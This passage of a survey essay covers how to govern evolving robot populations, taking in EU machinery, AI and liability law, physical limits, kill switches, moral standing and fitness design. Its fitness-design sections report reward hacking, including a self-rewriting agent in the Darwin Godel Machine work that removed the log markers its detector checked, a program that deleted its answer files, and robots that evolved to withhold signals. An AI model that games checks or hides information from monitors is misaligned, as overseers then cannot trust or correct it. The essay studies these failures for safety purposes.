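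Most of these checks suit an evolving population, but the limit on the size of a change does not transfer easily. A mutation in one gene may add a leg, and a child that combines two parents may resemble neither. Inspectors would have to measure how differently the child behaves from its parents, because robots with similar genotypes may behave very differently. Returning the population to an earlier state is possible if the records are good, but it means retrieving the new robots and building others from old genotypes.

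The survey names three gaps in governance:

- **Standards:** Robot-safety standards assume a machine whose behaviour is certified once and then stays the same. They give no clear way to recertify one that changes.
- **Audit:** There is no agreed way to examine a change afterwards, which would require a record of what changed and what effect it had. Such a record is easier to keep when the change is in readable code than when it is in the weights of a neural network.
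- **Responsibility:** If a behaviour that nobody programmed injures someone, it is unclear whether the manufacturer or the operator should answer for it. Nguyen and colleagues even list the evolution mechanism itself as a candidate.

A mechanism cannot be held responsible, so blaming it would leave the responsibility gap open. Nguyen and colleagues are right, though, that settling responsibility depends on the other two gaps. A court needs to know what changed and needs a standard to judge it by. Lineage records would show what changed but would not supply the standard.

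### Machines that change under European law

European Union law already has rules for machines whose behaviour changes. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or starts using it. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains.

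The regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, which would probably cover the mother robot. Robots surveying a rain forest would be less likely to qualify. Building them for its own use does not exempt an organisation, because it then counts as their manufacturer.

Manufacturers of machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" have extra duties. Their risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of that behaviour. The control system must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Where software makes safety decisions, the machine must record data on them, and the manufacturer must keep the data available for a year. The machine must not be able to change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the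 change could lead to a hazard.

This is effectively approval against fixed limits, though it isn't called that. The manufacturer defines the limits before the machine goes into use, and the machine may change its behaviour only within them.

According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, third-party assessment is also compulsory for safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. An example might be a learned system that detects people and stops the robot. The adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), lists opacity, autonomy and dependence on data among the reasons. According to the same text, the requirement should not apply to software that cannot learn or evolve. A controller that evolved on a breeding farm and was then frozen might therefore be exempt, even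 though nobody designed it.

The rules fit a breeding farm that stops evolution and makes identical copies of its best robot. The manufacturer assesses one design, keeps production consistent, and marks each copy with its model or series and its year of construction. The rules fit continuing evolution much less well, because "self-evolving" refers to a machine that changes during its own life. A newborn robot is a new machine rather than a changed version of its parent, and it may be the only one of its type.

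Read literally, the regulation would require the maker to assess every newborn robot, document it, and issue a declaration that it meets the requirements. A factory that builds two robots a day would have to do about 730 assessments a year. This is burdensome but not unreasonable, and the law provides for it. The regulation's annexes, as listed by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, include one procedure for verifying a single unit and another based on full quality assurance. Under the second, an outside body approves the manufacturer's system for designing, making and checking its products. This is the closest the regulation comes to approving the process, but it still assumes that the manufacturer designs the machines.

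A change to a robot already in use counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and if it creates or increases a danger that calls for certain new protective measures. Whoever carries out the modification must then have the machine assessed again. But in a fleet whose robots exchange control code, no person carries out the change. The manufacturer might also argue that it foresaw every result because it planned for the code to evolve, even though it could not have described any of those results. Regulators could prevent this by accepting a change as foreseen only if the manufacturer had described its effects beforehand, at least as a range.

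### What the AI Act still requires of robots

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, deals with change more directly, defining AI systems to include those that may show "adaptiveness" after deployment. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, overriding them and stopping them. If such a system keeps learning in use, its developers must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence what the system learns next. For instance, robots that avoided steep slopes would report few falls, and breeders who relied on those reports might stop testing robots on slopes.

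The most relevant provision covers changes that a developer has determined in advance. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if the system continues to learn, changes that the developer specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, so the approval covers a range of changes. A maker of evolving robots could try to use this provision by submitting the range of possible genotypes and the performance it promises for all of them.

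Since July 2026, most of this has no longer applied directly to robots that count as machinery. To avoid two overlapping sets of rules, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act under which only a few articles apply. The European Commission must instead add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a rule it can adopt under powers the legislators give it. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are AI standards for machinery, manufacturers whose systems meet the AI Act's standards may presume that they comply.

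*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the list of provisions that the Commission has to carry over. The list includes provisions on human oversight, systems that continue to learn, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It omits the exemption for changes determined in advance, which is in a different part of the AI Act. Makers of evolving robots may therefore have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's vaguer idea of a change that was "foreseen or planned".

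Another omission is the duty to help whoever takes over a system. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its legal provider under the amended Act. The original provider must then share technical documents and disclose known limitations and failures. Such a rule would be useful when one organisation breeds robots and another continues the lineage, but the Commission does not have to extend it to machinery.

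Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the move for leaving AI in machines without equivalent rules until 2028, and reports that the Commission has begun work on the delegated act. The criticism is fair for subjects such as data quality and bias, but the gap is smaller for robots that change their behaviour, because the rules on self-evolving machines take effect in January 2027.

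AI that serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in the AI Act, such as some safety functions in critical infrastructure, is still directly subject to the act. Its obligations for such AI were due to apply in August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Research before a product reaches the market is exempt, but testing in real-world conditions is not (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A breeding experiment in a real forest might therefore not be exempt.

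The amendment also shows how much the law relies on a product's design staying the same. A developer that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new obligations begin may keep selling units of "the same type and model" without meeting those obligations, as long as the design stays unchanged. A developer of evolving robots could rarely use this exemption, because the design changes with almost every birth.

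### Liability for what a robot becomes

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers pay for harm that their defective products cause, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It does not require approval. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning or acquire new features.

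The directive's introductory recitals go further, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This is close to the coin-toss argument about responsibility. But manufacturers generally have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A manufacturer of evolved robots would be tempted to use this defence, and courts would have to decide whether a risk can be undiscoverable when the manufacturer deliberately built a process to produce surprises.

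In practice, the maker would need insurance and good records. Under the directive, courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. A breeder who could not show which controller a robot was running at the time of an accident would have a weak defence.

The directive also covers digital manufacturing files, which are templates that automated machines can use to make physical objects. A genotype that a factory can use to build a robot may well be such a file, so a company that sold genotypes could be liable even if it never built a robot. Covering these files suits evolving robots better than most product law does, because the file passes from one generation to the next.

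A claimant still has to identify a defective product and the business responsible for it. That is straightforward if one company runs the only factory. If robots bred without anyone's permission, nobody would have put the offspring on the market. The injured person might have to argue that an ancestor was defective when its maker sold it, because it could have dangerous descendants. The directive also compensates only people, mainly for injury and damage to private property, so it would not cover harm to the nesting birds.

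### Limits that do not depend on form

The main objection to this approach is that people can't set limits for something they haven't imagined. Nguyen and colleagues concede that nobody can specify in advance every change a humanoid might make to itself, and a humanoid at least keeps roughly the same body. A rule about guards on wheels is useless if the next generation rolls on its whole body, and a list of forbidden tools will omit any tool nobody has thought of.

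Supporters can reply that many limits do not need to mention a robot's form. People can limit how hard a robot pushes, how fast it moves, where it goes and how many robots there are. A robot that weighs two kilograms and cannot exceed half a metre a second has at most a quarter of a joule of energy from its forward movement, whether it walks, rolls or slithers. Such limits also let an authority approve a range of designs that nobody could test one by one. The authority needs a good reason to believe that no design in the range can exceed the limits, but it does not need to know what the designs look like.

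The reply is largely right, but a robot's shape still affects what a limit achieves. A force of 50 newtons, about the weight of five kilograms, is a gentle push if it comes from a flat pad of 50 square centimetres. An edge with a contact area of 0.1 square centimetres would apply the same force at 500 times the pressure and could cut someone. People would therefore have to limit pressure as well as force.

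Limits on components have a similar problem. A motor that turns at three radians a second moves the end of a 20-centimetre leg at 60 centimetres a second. If the leg evolves to three times that length, the same motor moves its end at 180 centimetres a second. Inspectors therefore have to apply the limit to the finished robot, at its fastest and sharpest points.

Limits on single robots may also fail when robots act together. Twenty robots that can each push with fifty newtons can together push with a thousand, so a limit on the total population would also need a limit on how many may gather in the same place.

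Physical limits also do not cover every kind of harm. Eiben and colleagues' stone-collecting robots could take a house apart slowly and gently enough to stay within limits on force and speed. A boundary around the house would stop them, but only if someone had thought to set one. Physical limits do not address domination, which requires no physical contact.

Limits on where robots may go do have one advantage over breeding, because breeding cannot change the robots already in the forest. If every robot has a location lock that is not part of its genotype, people can redraw the boundary to protect the nesting birds, and the existing robots will obey it as soon as they receive the new map.

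## The case for accepting less control

A location lock is useful only while someone can send the robots a new map, and evolving robots would be most useful in places where that is difficult. Some researchers think people should accept weaker control there, because tight control would remove the reason for using evolution. Others worry that control stifles invention, and a few ask whether people might owe an evolving population something. None of them proposes giving up control completely.

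### Where nobody can design or supervise

Engineers are good at designing robots for orderly places whose conditions they know in advance, but a rain forest is not such a place. Eiben says it is unclear whether a robot there should have legs, wheels or both, or whether it should be small enough to slip through the vegetation or heavy enough to crush it. Seafloors, caves and other planets pose the same problem, and Eiben and colleagues add ultra-deep mines and nuclear power plants. People can use a garden to breed robots for a forest, but they can't build a mock-up of a place nobody has seen. A Type 4 system, which runs without human help, would also keep adapting if conditions changed.

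Requiring a person to approve every robot would remove much of this benefit. Suppose a colony on another planet produces a legless robot that drags itself along with one arm. An inspector on Earth might reject it as a failure, even if it was the only design that did not sink into the dust. The more the inspector's judgement counted, the more the robots would resemble what an engineer would have designed without seeing the planet.

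Ellery and Eiben make a different practical argument in *To evolve or not to evolve*. They considered building all their Moon machines in central factories, but rejected this as impractical because it would remove much of the appeal of machines that copy themselves. In their plan, every machine makes two more in each generation, so the population triples each time and one machine becomes about 1.6 million in 13 generations. A factory that built two machines a day would need almost 2,200 years to make as many.

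Eiben's colony has to evolve but can manage with one factory, while Ellery's machines have to multiply but must not evolve. Neither project needs a population that both evolves and multiplies without limit, so the practical argument does not justify one.

### Control and invention

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe a tension between control and creativity in open-ended search, which keeps producing new things instead of working towards one specified result. A designer can reward speed to get a fast robot, but to get continual invention can only set up conditions in which something good might appear. That role is more like regulating an economy than designing a product.

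Evolving robots can depart from people's intentions in two ways. People may want a habitable planet but reward robots for surviving and reproducing, which might not produce one. Robots that learn may also acquire drives of their own, as humans did. Evolution favoured human desires that led to reproduction, and people now satisfy those desires while using birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this is not simply a failure, because nearly everything of moral worth in human life, including love and justice, comes from pursuing ends other than reproduction. Tying agents tightly to the incentives that produced them might therefore prevent the best results as well as the worst.

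The comparison leaves out who could be harmed. Nobody loses when people disregard what evolution selected them for, because evolution has no interests, but a robot population that began pursuing its own goals might neglect or damage the interests of the people who started the colony.

Ecoffet and colleagues also imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other. The controlled society would probably make little progress, while the free one might publish better ways to make biological weapons.

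The paper suggests several options between these extremes. People could choose among the results of a search, change its incentives while it runs, or step in when an agent is about to do harm. Because human attention is limited, a program trained on human preferences could make some of the choices. Researchers could study how predictable such systems are while little is at stake, for example by copying a run halfway through and seeing how far the copies diverge. They could also look for ways to discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying a catastrophic one. This is especially important for physical robots, because the trial itself can injure someone.

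People could also let the search run freely and tame the resulting robots afterwards. The paper cites an experiment that produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. One factory would need about four years to build that many generations of 100 robots. But the paper also cites the cane toads released in Australia, which did great ecological damage and didn't solve the problem they were meant to. The fox breeders decided which foxes mated, and nobody could do that with the toads. Taming therefore works only if people still control reproduction when they start.

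Ecoffet and colleagues admit that they can offer few confident recommendations. A later paper, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025), uses a definition of open-endedness with two conditions. An observer who stops learning will always find some later products harder to predict, while one who keeps studying the products gets better at predicting them. Open-endedness therefore involves some loss of predictability by definition, but continued observation reduces it. Most robot evolution so far is not open-ended in this sense, because each run aims at one fixed score and stops at a good design.

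Sheth and colleagues also argue that no open-ended system can maximise speed, novelty and safety at once. Their example is a network of AI agents that reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its library of add-on skills. This fits the claim but does not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. If the claim is right, it is fairly good news for robots that need a factory, because they evolve slowly anyway and so have more room to combine novelty with safety.

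Sheth and colleagues would accept weaker guarantees for art and games, but they would constrain robotics more carefully until oversight improves. They suggest keeping the search close to behaviours already known to be safe, or limiting how much each product may differ from the last. Either rule could exclude a sudden change from legs to a rolling body, and such changes are a large part of why evolution is useful in an unfamiliar place. Some critics object that safety measures would undermine the benefits of open-ended AI. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want early analysis of the risks, not broad constraints, but this doesn't settle how much invention their own limits would prevent.

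A compromise that gives up less is to leave variation free and be strict about what persists. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers some support for this from experiments on self-improving AI agents. The researchers took one archive of agents and varied the rules for which were eligible for selection. Failures arose without any attack or harmful instruction, and selection then determined whether they stayed active. For robots, the compromise would mean testing strange designs inside the factory and setting strict rules for which may leave it or have descendants. However, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) warns that if the selection criterion is flawed, a more effective search may only reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

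### Whether people could owe a population anything

Eiben and colleagues give two reasons to extend moral consideration to evolving robots. The first is that the robots can reproduce, which Eiben and colleagues regard as the crucial difference between life and non-life in biology. The second is that the robots have evolved, so they are not just the result of human design. People who came to see the robots as a form of artificial life might feel obligations towards the whole population, as they do towards whales or dogs. Shutting the population down might then need justification. Eiben and colleagues ask whether this would be switching off a machine or killing a living being, but do not answer.

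Neither the ability to reproduce nor an evolutionary origin seems sufficient to create obligations towards a robot. Bacteria reproduce and have evolved, yet people kill them without hesitation. A mule is normally sterile, but its owner should still treat it decently. Whales, dogs and mules can all suffer, which is a more convincing reason for obligations towards them. A robot that could suffer would deserve consideration even if an engineer had designed every part of it.

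One definition of life is a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. In *To evolve or not to evolve*, Ellery and Eiben ask whether a machine that error correction prevents from evolving is not alive, is alive with a suppressed capacity to evolve, or is just evolving very slowly. If moral standing depended on the answer, engineers might be able to remove a machine's moral standing by adding check digits to a file, which is hard to believe.

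The AI researcher Joanna Bryson objects to building such machines at all. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), Bryson argues that people must decide whether robots deserve moral consideration rather than discover it, because societies make both their robots and their ethics. An earlier version of the paper concludes that people are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Bryson uses "slaves" to mean owned servants that are not persons. Bryson argues that people remain responsible for a robot even if they only specify how it acquires its intelligence. That would cover people who design an evolutionary process.

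This position is nevertheless somewhat harder to apply to evolving robots. In slides for the *Ethics panel* at IJCAI, an AI conference, Bryson says that people determine robots' goals, and that this authorship is "fundamentally different" from their relationship to humans "or other evolved systems". An evolved robot fits both categories, since people started the process but may not have chosen the robot's goals. An engineer can decline to build a machine that might suffer, but a breeder might learn only after many generations that the population had become capable of suffering. To follow Bryson's rule, people would need more control, and need it earlier, because they would have to watch for the relevant traits and stop evolution before those traits appeared.

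Even if a population had some moral standing, people could stop it from reproducing without killing any robots, because the existing ones would keep working. People could also store the genotypes and restart the population later, which they can't do with an extinct species. Destroying robots that might be able to suffer would need a much stronger justification.

### Growing fond of robots

People may find it hard to stop robots even if the robots have no moral standing. Eiben and colleagues point out that human emotions evolved for dealing with other people and familiar animals. If some robots evolved big eyes, an appealing way of moving or "lovely" sounds, people might give them extra energy, let them reproduce or hesitate to use the kill switch. Those features would then spread, even if no robot intended to charm people.

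Bryson's experience suggests that people need little encouragement to feel moral concern for a robot. In the mid-1990s, Bryson was working on a humanoid robot that did not function at all. Many well-educated colleagues who saw it or just heard about it said it would be unethical to unplug it, though they cannot have been responding to anything the robot did.

Attachment is likely to weaken control most in homes and on breeding farms, where people see the robots every day. People far from a seafloor colony would have fewer chances to become attached to it. To limit this effect, a project could have someone who works only from test results choose the parents, and it could write down its shutdown conditions before building the first robot.

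### How much remoteness excuses

A remote location makes a robot's mistakes less serious only if their effects stay there. Another planet probably comes closest to meeting this condition. The seafloor has cables and animals that a robot could damage or injure, and water carries pollution elsewhere. A damaged reactor may be almost impossible to enter but still be near a town, so a robot that cut the wrong pipe there could harm residents.

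Distance also makes mistakes harder to correct. A radio signal to Mars takes at most about 22 minutes, which hardly matters if a factory takes twelve hours to build each robot, but replacement equipment would take months to arrive. In the extreme case of probes that copy themselves from star to star, *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) notes that kill switches that rely on central supplies would not work. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that releasing such probes would be so irresponsible that no intelligent species would do it. Ellery thinks people will not give up self-replicating machines because they are too useful, but this prediction does not make releasing them acceptable.

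Ellery and Eiben (2019) warn against settling for less control over learning and evolution. They write that "partial control is no control", and that it is more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control. This is a good reason not to trust a safeguard beyond what it limits. It is less convincing as a general rule, because a firm cap on the number of robots does control their number, even if it doesn't control their behaviour.

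### What its supporters could accept

Supporters of remote evolution lose nothing by accepting a stop command until someone uses it, and Eiben lists a switch that stops evolution among the prerequisites for evolving physical robots. However, it is hard to make sure that the command will work. Sheth and colleagues describe an AI agent that lost an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting its user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. Radio signals also barely penetrate seawater, so a radio command may not reach an underwater factory. It would be safer to have the factory stop by itself unless people renew its permission to run.

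Ellery and Eiben's other kill switch is to stop sending salt from Earth. Their Moon machines need sodium and chlorine, which are scarce there, to make motors and other parts, so without the salt they could no longer replicate. The method would not work on Mars, according to the paper, but a colony there might depend on ready-made processors from Earth.

A limited stock of processors would also cap the population. A colony with 500 processors could never have more than 500 working robots, but it could keep evolving by moving processors from worn-out robots to new ones. It would adapt more slowly because it would test fewer designs at a time.

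Ellery's machines would need a much higher cap. Ellery proposes a counter modelled on telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which shorten as cells divide. Each machine would have a row of blank memory cells and physically remove one whenever it replicated, and its offspring would inherit the shortened row. Thirteen cells would allow the 1.6 million machines in the example above. But a machine that makes two offspring per generation needs a second counter, and Ellery warns that if the second counter fails, replication could continue unchecked, like a cancer. As a backup, Ellery suggests a stored computer virus that disables any machine that starts a third offspring.

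A sealed site suits a reactor, where the building already encloses the robots and contamination is a reason to leave them inside. Nobody can wall off the open seafloor, but robots that can recharge only at one station cannot go far from it. Supporters of evolution in the wild would probably refuse to seal off part of a rain forest, because it would offer little more than the garden where people could already breed robots. They could accept a cap and a permission that expires almost anywhere, as long as nobody on Earth had to approve the shape of each new robot.

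## Can a fitness measure carry human purposes?

A population cap and an expiring permission limit how many robots exist and how long they evolve, but neither makes the robots useful or considerate. If nobody approves each new robot, people's wishes can affect the population only through selection, which in most systems means through a fitness score.

### Four ways to build a wish into selection

Suppose again that people want forest robots to survey as much ground as possible without disturbing nesting birds. They could subtract points for each disturbance. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) uses such penalties in an evolutionary search for good layouts of the objects around a robot arm. For example, a layout loses points if it puts an object within 15 centimetres of the arm's working end. But even with a penalty, a robot that disturbs nests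 can still outscore one that doesn't if it surveys enough extra ground.

A hard constraint disqualifies any robot that violates it, however well the robot does otherwise. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) applies one to a physical robot that builds up a repertoire of skills by trial and error. The robot's program never adds a skill that falls outside a set defined as safe. Training also gives safety increasing weight until the robot reliably meets the safety conditions, and only then shifts the emphasis to practising skills and earning rewards. Although this robot learns rather than breeds, a breeder could use the same rule to choose parents. In hardware, the rule is limited because the program can reject an unsafe state only after the robot has been in it.

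People can also keep their objectives separate. Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, point out that designers often add terms such as speed and obstacle avoidance into one score, and that conflicting terms are hard to balance. A multi-objective search keeps every robot that no other robot beats on all objectives. If one robot surveys ten hectares and disturbs five nests, and another surveys eight and disturbs none, the search keeps both. It discards a third that surveys seven and disturbs two, because the second robot is better on both objectives. People can then choose among the robots that remain instead of guessing in advance how many hectares a nest is worth. Until they choose, though, the robot that disturbs five nests can still become a parent of later robots.

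Finally, a person can pick the parents, as the domestication argument assumes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes Picbreeder, where users breed pictures by choosing which ones to combine. One of its creators, Kenneth Stanley, was breeding from a picture of an alien face when the eyes moved down and began to look like the wheels of a car. He started selecting for a car and soon had one. With a formula, the target would not have changed halfway through, which is why human selection is the best of the four methods for tracking people's reasons. But people can select only on what they notice, and they have time to look at only so many robots. Eiben suggests combining human selection with an algorithm that would do most of the sorting.

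### What selection acts on

All four methods work by changing who leaves descendants. The Price equation, named after George Price, who published it in 1970, describes what follows from that. In the form used in *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, with slightly different symbols, it is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wδ)

- **z** is the value of some trait in one robot, such as the length of its legs. For a trait that a robot either has or lacks, z is 1 or 0.
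- **Δz̄** is the change in the population's average value of that trait from one generation to the next.
- **w** is the robot's relative fitness, meaning the number of descendants it leaves divided by the average number for the population.
- **Cov(w, z)** is the covariance between the two. It is positive if robots with more of the trait leave more descendants, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if there is no such association. This term is the effect of selection.
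- **δ** is the difference between a parent's trait and the average of its offspring's, which might come from mutation or from faults in construction.
- **E(wδ)** is the average of w times δ over all parents, so parents with many offspring count for more. This term is the effect of imperfect transmission.

The score that people set is not a term in the equation and has an effect only by changing w, reproductive success. Anything else that changes w has an effect in the same way, and any heritable trait that is positively correlated with w will spread, whatever the reason for the correlation. If the best surveyor in a small population happens to have a heritable red casing, red casings will become more common even though they do not help robots survey.

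To find out what the population is being selected for, a breeder has to compare the robots that left many descendants with those that left few. The breeder can't learn this by reading the fitness formula.

### Robots that strip parked cars

Suppose a city breeds robots to collect scrap metal. Each robot's score is its average number of points per outing over many outings, and it leaves offspring in proportion to that score. Robots that collect only scrap score 10. A mutant that also strips parts from parked cars would score 14 without penalties. Inspectors catch it on 20% of its outings and deduct 10 points each time, so its score is 14 − 0.2 × 10 = 12.

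Even with the penalty, strippers leave 1.2 offspring for every one that an honest robot leaves, so the ratio of strippers to honest robots grows by a fifth each generation. If strippers start as 1% of the population, they make up about half of it after 25 generations. Their early growth is easy to miss because they are still just under 10% after 13 generations. The Price equation gives the same result one generation at a time. In the first generation, the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 2 ÷ 10.02, or about 0.002, which raises the share of strippers from 1% to 1.2%. Once they are half the population, the same advantage adds 4.5 percentage points in a single generation.

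Stripping stops being an advantage when the expected penalty exceeds the 4 points it gains. If inspectors detect 20% of cases, the penalty must be more than 20 points. If the penalty is 10 points, they must detect more than 40% of cases. Weaker enforcement slows the growth of stripping but doesn't stop it.

Selection then also favours any heritable trait that lowers detection. Suppose some strippers work only after dark, which halves their risk. With a penalty of 10, they average 13 and gradually replace the other strippers. If the city raises the penalty to 25, ordinary strippers average 9 and die out, but the nocturnal ones average 11.5 and still beat the honest robots. The higher penalty makes evasion worth more, because cutting the chance of detection by ten percentage points now saves 2.5 points instead of 1. But it also keeps ordinary strippers rare, so there are fewer robots in which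 a mutation for night work could help evade inspectors. How these effects balance depends on how often each mutation arises.

A hard constraint works much better with the same inspectors. If the city bars any robot caught once in ten outings from breeding, only about 11% of ordinary strippers remain eligible, and the trait disappears. Catching strippers on just over 3% of outings would be enough to eliminate the trait. But a stripper caught on only 2% of outings would have an 82% chance of never being caught in those ten outings, and its lineage would still outgrow the robots that don't strip.

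Chance also matters when numbers are small. If the number of offspring varies randomly around its average, following a Poisson distribution, a single stripping robot's lineage dies out about two times in three, despite its advantage. Hardware is also slow to build, which gives inspectors time. One factory would need over three years to build 25 generations of 100 robots. Inspectors would lose that time if stripping were a habit of the controller and robots copied controllers from each other.

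### Meeting the score and missing the purpose

Lehman and his co-authors asked for stories of surprising results from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, and published 32 of the stories. In many, the winning programs or creatures had earned their high scores in ways that nobody wanted.

In 1994 Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average ground speed over ten seconds. Sims hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement, but they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of them adding a somersault. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, scoring them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that started lowest, and some creatures improved their scores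 almost tenfold. These had a heavy head on a long pole, and as they toppled head first, the foot of the pole swung into the air.

Programs that evolved to repair other programs did similar things. One set of tests checked that a sorting program's output was in order, and the highest-scoring repair always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another project, the score compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, after which it and all the competing programs received perfect scores. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved a system to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The solutions with near-perfect scores applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero.

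Testing real machines avoids simulation faults such as overflow errors, but an experiment by Adrian Thompson suggests that a fitness measure can still miss what people want. Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to tell two signals apart, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on quirks of that particular chip. The fitness score measured performance only under the test conditions, so evolution did not select for circuits that would work elsewhere.

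These anecdotes were chosen because they were surprising, so they can't show how often fitness scores select for the wrong thing. Lehman and colleagues do think that a gap between what people meant to select and what they selected is probably the most common kind of surprise in the field. They also report that correcting the score or banning certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs. Each correction, though, depended on someone checking more than the score. Krcah's tenfold improvement looked like a success until Krcah watched the creatures move. Such a mistake wastes an afternoon in simulation, but a physical tower that has evolved to fall over may land on somebody, and correcting the score means building new generations of robots.

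The same problem appears in AI agents that rewrite their own code. The system described in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) was meant to reduce how often an agent falsely reported using a software tool. One version scored highly by removing the log markers that the detector checked for, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding the check helps against a language model that could otherwise read it. It would do little against random mutation, which can produce a program that deletes the answer files, as happened earlier, without any information about what the files are for.

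A milder case from robotics concerns collisions. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) compares two controllers for four simulated robots exploring an area, each produced by a different evolutionary method. The researchers tested both, without retraining between tests, under a lenient rule that let robots recover from a collision and a strict one that left them stuck for the rest of the trial. Changing the rule showed that one controller had evolved to avoid collisions cautiously, while the other explored aggressively and depended on being able to recover. Under the strict rule, the aggressive controller's crashed robots became obstacles for the others.

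### Robots that evolved to withhold information

Selection can also affect what robots reveal. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, simulated 1,000 robots in 100 groups of ten. Each group searched a three-metre square containing a food source and a poison source, which looked the same from a distance. For each unit of time, a robot gained a point if it was near the food and lost one if it was near the poison. It could also switch on a blue light visible to the others. The top 20% of robots became parents, and the researchers ran 500 generations in each of 20 separate populations.

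At first the robots flashed at random. As they became better at finding food, more of them gathered near it, so blue light became a clue to where the food was. Other robots then evolved to approach the light. But only eight of the ten could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that flashed beside the food attracted competitors and lost points. The information carried by the light peaked in generation 16 and then fell steeply. After about 50 generations, robots were less likely to flash near food than near poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never flashed near food.

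The score counted only time spent near food and poison, with no reward for secrecy, and flashing used no energy. In terms of the Price equation, flashing near food covaried negatively with reproductive success because of how the other robots reacted to it.

Some robots nevertheless kept flashing, and about 11% did so more than half the time they were near food. As the light became less informative, fewer robots followed it, so flashing did less harm to the robot that did it, and selection against it weakened. Meanwhile, mutation kept reintroducing flashing, an effect captured by the transmission term. When Mitri and colleagues made mutation and recombination a hundred times rarer halfway through, flashing near food fell by a third.

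If people had been using the blue lights to see which robots had found food, they would have lost most of that information, even though no one was trying to deceive them. Signals that robots send to coordinate with each other are therefore a poor basis for monitoring, unless sending them has no effect on which robots reproduce.

The result depends on how people set up the competition. Each robot competed as an individual, in a randomly mixed group of unrelated robots. Lehman and colleagues report that robots in related experiments evolved to announce food under conditions that favoured altruism. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* concludes that swarms do better at the user's task when each robot's interest is closely aligned with the welfare of its group. Designers could therefore score whole groups or put relatives together. Robots would then share more information with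 one another, but this helps people only if they can read the signals too.

### When survival and the task compete

Where robots must survive on their own, the score is only one influence on w. Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014) tried to give survival and the task separate roles in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*. They simulated 100 small wheeled robots whose controllers evolved while their bodies stayed the same. An active robot drove around for about 2,000 time steps, broadcasting its genotype over a short distance. It then stopped for 200 steps as an "egg" and collected genotypes from robots that passed by. Environmental selection favoured robots that moved around a lot, because they reached more eggs. The task was to collect coloured pucks. Each genotype arrived with a count of the pucks its robot had collected, and the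 egg used those counts to choose its next controller.

Over 64 runs, the robots became steadily better at collecting pucks. They spread their genotypes as well as robots did in a comparison where the eggs chose at random. But Haasdijk and colleagues acknowledge that the demands of the task and the environment hardly conflicted, because driving around helps a robot find both eggs and pucks.

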